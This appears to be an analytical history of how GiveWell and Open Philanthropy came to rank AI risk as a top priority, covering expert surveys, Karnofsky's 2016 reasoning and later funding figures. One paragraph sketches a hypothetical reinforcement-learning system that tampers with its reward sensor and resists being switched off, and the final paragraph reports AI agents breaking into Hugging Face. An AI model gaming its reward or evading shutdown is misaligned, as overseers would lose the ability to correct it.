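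Beckstead accepted that the panel was the more important source but thought the survey should count too. The panel's organisers might have been less worried than their colleagues, and its report might have glossed over a dissenting minority. Its members might even have considered chances of 5% and 10% a "low likelihood". Even if every non-respondent was unconcerned, the survey would still show that a sizeable part of the field took the risk seriously. The numbers support this last point, since a median of 5% among 29 respondents means that about 15 of the hundred people originally asked gave a fast jump at least a 5% chance.

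Beckstead also denied that the disagreement was only about words. Berger was using the experts' lack of concern as a reason to take AI less seriously. But Beckstead argued that most people who had never thought about the subject would be *more* worried if they learned that many experts put the risk of catastrophe between 0.1% and 0.5%.

In his last reply, Berger maintained that most researchers did not see a substantial risk, but conceded that this was "totally compatible" with probabilities high enough to justify GiveWell's concern. If so, the researchers' attitude was partly a judgement about how large a risk has to be before it matters, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority on that. A funder could accept their numbers and still decide to act. Berger had put the remaining risk from asteroids at about 0.001% per century, so 0.5% is very large by comparison, even though it assumes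 that someone builds human-level AI.

His better defence was that the numbers might mean little. He suggested that people are often unwilling to give odds of 1,000 to 1 even against things they consider very unlikely. If so, someone who answered 0.5% might have meant little more than that they doubted it.

### What AI researchers have said since

Much larger surveys have since covered similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Their median probability that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level was 10%. Multiplying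 the two gives 0.5% again, and this estimate has all the same weaknesses as the earlier one.

The median hides how widely respondents disagreed. Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that individual answers to a more direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%. Grace and colleagues review other surveys that found lower figures. A 2019 survey had a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. In a 2022 survey, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 0.38%.

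These results mostly support Beckstead's view on the size of the estimates, since 38% of the 2023 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But the attitude Berger described persists. Two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said people's concerns about AI risk were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

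Non-response is still a problem, because only about 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that the result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is much stronger evidence than two extra replies, though it cannot rule out that the other 85% would have answered differently.

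A 2023 study cited by AI Impacts also gives some support to Berger's suspicion about odds. Karger and colleagues showed some people the odds of a few rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Those people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a per cent would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. The reply is reasonable, but an effect that large is a reason not to rely on the difference between 0.1% and 0.5%.

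Berger, Karnofsky and Beckstead had all accepted that experts saw little to do yet, but expert opinion has since partly changed. In 2023, 54% of survey respondents called the problem Russell describes very important or among the most important in the field, though they still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016.

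AI researchers may have become more worried since 2023, when 35% of those surveyed said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

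## How AI became a top priority by 2016

By spring 2016, Open Philanthropy planned to spend more senior staff time on artificial intelligence than on any other cause. Less than two years earlier, Berger had ranked AI third and was unsure it belonged on the shortlist. In between, the staff became convinced that the risk was serious, then that other donors had not already dealt with it, and then that there was useful work to fund.

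### The Puerto Rico conference

After Berger's post, GiveWell kept asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments about AI risk. It paused the inquiry when it heard that the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. Howie Lempel, who had taken over the catastrophic-risk work from Berger, attended in January 2015 with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised GiveWell. After the conference, many prominent AI researchers called in an open letter for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million to fund such research.

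This weakened Berger's main reason for caution, his deference to expert opinion. In March 2015 GiveWell reported that the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of relevant experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful preparation could begin.

But the letter was broad, and signing it did not commit anyone to the more extreme worries. GiveWell acknowledged this in a write-up on AI later in 2015, now on Coefficient Giving's website. The staff did not know how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. They saw reason to take the problem more seriously if the signatories did think so. If not, signing without a disclaimer suggested that the signatories had not engaged with the question, which also concerned the staff. On this reasoning, the signatures support the cause whatever the signatories meant, so they are weak evidence of how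 large the risk is. They are better evidence that the experts had no strong unstated objection.

### Musk's gift and the two spreadsheets

GiveWell's March update came with a spreadsheet that sorted catastrophic risks into five tiers. Biosecurity was the only one in the first tier. AI was in the second, along with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that cut across several risks. A revised version of the spreadsheet came out later that year.

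| Cause | Risk | Opportunities for a funder | Plan in March 2015 | Plan in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | High | Relatively strong | Tier 1: hire a specialist | Search for a full-time specialist |
| Artificial intelligence | High | Highly uncertain | Tier 2: monitor | Trial hire for a full-time role |
| Geoengineering | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Tier 2: grants to build up the field | Tier 2, but unlikely to be a priority soon |
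| Geomagnetic storms | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Tier 2: look into research on the power grid | Tier 2, but unlikely to be a priority soon |
| Nuclear weapons | Medium-high | Not many suitable ones left | Tier 3: watch for outstanding opportunities | Tier 3, but unlikely to be a priority soon |

The later version is undated, but it is almost certainly the revised spreadsheet that GiveWell announced in its update of 17 September 2015. Its entries match that update, and it uses two levels of catastrophe that *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead 2015) defined on 13 August.

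AI and biosecurity were the only causes GiveWell rated as high risk in March, so the obstacle to prioritising AI was now crowdedness rather than importance. Musk's $10 million was several times the combined budgets of the small organisations already in the field, and GiveWell didn't know what it would leave unfunded. Karnofsky later recalled worrying that whatever had convinced him to believe in the cause might have convinced other donors too, in which case AI would no longer be neglected.

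The institute's call for research proposals drew over 300 applications, which asked for nearly $100 million in total, almost ten times Musk's gift. The applications showed that there was demand for money, but not that there were $100 million worth of good projects. After a long investigation, GiveWell recommended adding only about $1.2 million, less than a quarter of the $5 million it had set as the minimum for a major grant. In September, GiveWell described its progress as "suboptimal in hindsight" because it could have made the same grant with less work and spent the time looking for a biosecurity specialist.

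The investigation still led GiveWell to change its plan. In March it had thought too few people were working on AI risk to keep a full-time specialist busy, but by September interest and the number of projects were growing fast enough that it was trying out a full-time specialist.

Geoengineering, Berger's second choice in 2014, became a lower priority. In March GiveWell had been "strongly considering" a grant, but it worried that a specialist would have to generate interest among people who were not yet looking for money. Berger had seen the field's small size as an advantage, but a field can also be too small for a funder to find anyone to fund. By September GiveWell no longer expected to work on geoengineering soon. Its ratings of the risk and the opportunities had not changed, so the reason was probably that AI and biosecurity took up the available staff time.

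AI also scored well on Beckstead's two levels of risk. A Level 1 event kills hundreds of millions of people, and a Level 2 event causes human extinction. He argued that a funder who cares about the far future should work on both, because civilisation might never fully recover from a Level 1 event. In the September spreadsheet, GiveWell rated only biosecurity and AI as high at both levels. It rated nuclear weapons high and geoengineering medium-high at Level 1, and both medium at Level 2.

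### The case Karnofsky made in 2016

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, published on 29 April 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy had tried out as a contractor, would work on it full time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each spend a significant share of their time on it. Karnofsky expected this to slow down other work, such as choosing new causes. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants but set no target for AI, where he mainly aimed to prepare for later grants. He did not plan to prioritise any other catastrophic risk. By 2025 the funder's website listed four focus areas under catastrophic risks, not including geoengineering: AI, biosecurity, forecasting, and building up the field as a whole.

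Karnofsky (2016) followed with his reasons in May in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete tests. For example, AI would probably qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people, or if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that brought about such a change.

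He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would give at least 1%. He wrote that without this estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area but would not have ranked so high.

Karnofsky gave surveys little weight. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, highly cited researchers' median date for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, but he thought people had mostly answered without much thought. He relied more on three close friends who were early in their careers as AI researchers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt. They were working with three other researchers on a list of the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long. Several of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly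 required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's guesses pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

Six people's views are a weak basis for an estimate that mattered so much. Karnofsky acknowledged that his friends were not a representative sample, and that he could not expect to convince outsiders because most of the conversations behind his view were undocumented. He said his estimate would have been lower mainly if the list of problems had been longer and more varied or the researchers' guesses had been lower, but both would have had to come from the same small group.

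The 10% is also not the chance of a catastrophe. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident did not have a high overall likelihood. Suppose that transformative AI, if it came, had a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The risk over 20 years would then be:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

The second 10% is only an illustration, but with it Karnofsky's estimate would reach the "1%+" that Berger had used in 2014 for his leading candidates, and would do so within 20 years instead of Berger's 50–100. Karnofsky considered even a problem 20 years away urgent for a philanthropist, because new fields take so long to build.

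Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be wasted. In a companion post, now on Coefficient Giving's website, he explained that this objection is much weaker if the technology might arrive within 20 years. He had also come across specific problems researchers could already work on.

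One of them concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns whatever behavior maximizes a numerical signal called "reward". A system that plays Atari games gets its reward from the score, which it can raise only by playing well. A more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then avoid being switched off so that nobody could fix the sensor. This would correctly solve the problem the programmers had set, but it wouldn't be what they wanted. Testing might not reveal the trick, because the system might find it only after becoming sophisticated and gaining access to a lot of real-world data. Researchers could try to design a system that pursues the actual goal instead of the signal.

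This explains what a funder could pay for much better than anything in the 2014 post. In June Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on problems of this kind. The paper made the argument more specific but added little independent support, because all three of his friends co-wrote it.

Even then he rated the cause's tractability only as "reasonable", against "extremely high" importance and "high" neglectedness. He saw few grants that were ready to make, and thought that clumsy work could do harm by encouraging exaggerated news coverage and premature regulation. Like Berger on catastrophic risks in general, he let importance and neglectedness make up for weaker tractability, but unlike Berger, he could point to particular projects.

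### The 25 conversations

Karnofsky knew that his views might come from what he called an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. He did not consider this a fatal problem. Still, before publishing, he and his colleagues tried to test their views on AI researchers they didn't know well, looking especially for sceptics. They asked for 35 conversations and had 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students and junior researchers.

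The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, though most had apparently spent little time on the subject. The staff became slightly more confident in the cause as a result.

A slight change in view was about right given the limits of these conversations. A few well-known researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample may have been missing the people whose objections mattered most. The conversations were often short, and because they were confidential, outsiders can't check the summary. The researchers were also talking to a funder that planned to spend money in their field, so they may have been less blunt. The conversations do support Karnofsky's suspicion from 2014 that many experts had not rejected the arguments but had never looked at them closely.

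### Karnofsky's account of his change of mind

In September 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) described how Karnofsky had gone from a sceptic of this work to an advocate. His longer account, which Open Philanthropy's blog linked to, begins in 2007, when he first heard the arguments from people connected with MIRI. He found them interesting but noticed that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he concluded that the experts probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

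In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI, which seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent" that chooses and carries out actions itself. His guess at the main counterargument was that people might instead build "tools", which would leave decisions to their users. He also rejected an argument he had heard from many of MIRI's supporters, though not from MIRI itself, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. He still rejected that argument in 2016, but he argued that his 10% estimate was different because it came from an investigation that could have produced a lower number, not just from being unable to rule the possibility out.

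Karnofsky's view of the experts began to shift in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. The biggest change came with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control and cause extinction. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. The progress of reinforcement learning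 also made him think agents might be easier to build than tools.

He came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risks combined technical and social questions, weren't relevant to any obvious near-term problem, and didn't fall within any particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

This helps explain why experts had been silent, and the 25 conversations are consistent with it. But if no field has the expertise, AI researchers can't serve as a check, since neither their doubts nor their agreement should count for much. Yet Karnofsky had treated the open letter and Russell's support as important evidence. His position is more consistent if he was only looking for a good objection and took the researchers' failure to produce one as the evidence. Even then, he and his advisers had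 to judge which objections were good. He acknowledged that his new views could be as flawed as his old ones, or more so, and wrote that he would not necessarily think a reader unreasonable for keeping the old ones.

### Where the money went

In 2014 Berger guessed that AI would receive less money than biosecurity or geoengineering. Under the April 2016 plans, AI would still receive less than biosecurity, but over a longer period his guess was badly wrong. Emily Oehlsen, the funder's president, gave recent figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* in early September 2026.

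| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the full year | Over $150 million so far |

AI received more than five times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI. That was almost twelve times the highest annual spending on any one cause that GiveWell had imagined when it set its goal for 2014. The funder's total giving has grown, and AI's share of it has risen from about a third in 2025 to an expected half in 2026.

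In March 2026, Berger, as chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that he had been "initially skeptical" that the work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. The letter, which links to his 2014 post, adds that for several years he had half expected progress in AI to slow down, and that people who predicted very advanced AI would arrive soon had been much more accurate than he had. He also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because creating new organisations takes so much staff time, though six months later Oehlsen expected it to roughly triple.

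Berger went further in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying that recent progress made the funder's early bets on AI "look quite prescient". He recalled the original reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which is much closer to Karnofsky's 2014 note than to what Berger wrote above it.

The progress Berger cites supports the judgement that AI would matter a great deal, but it can't show that the grants made AI safer. Smith offers one piece of evidence on that point. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for software developers. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the attack, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds. Berger said this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy.
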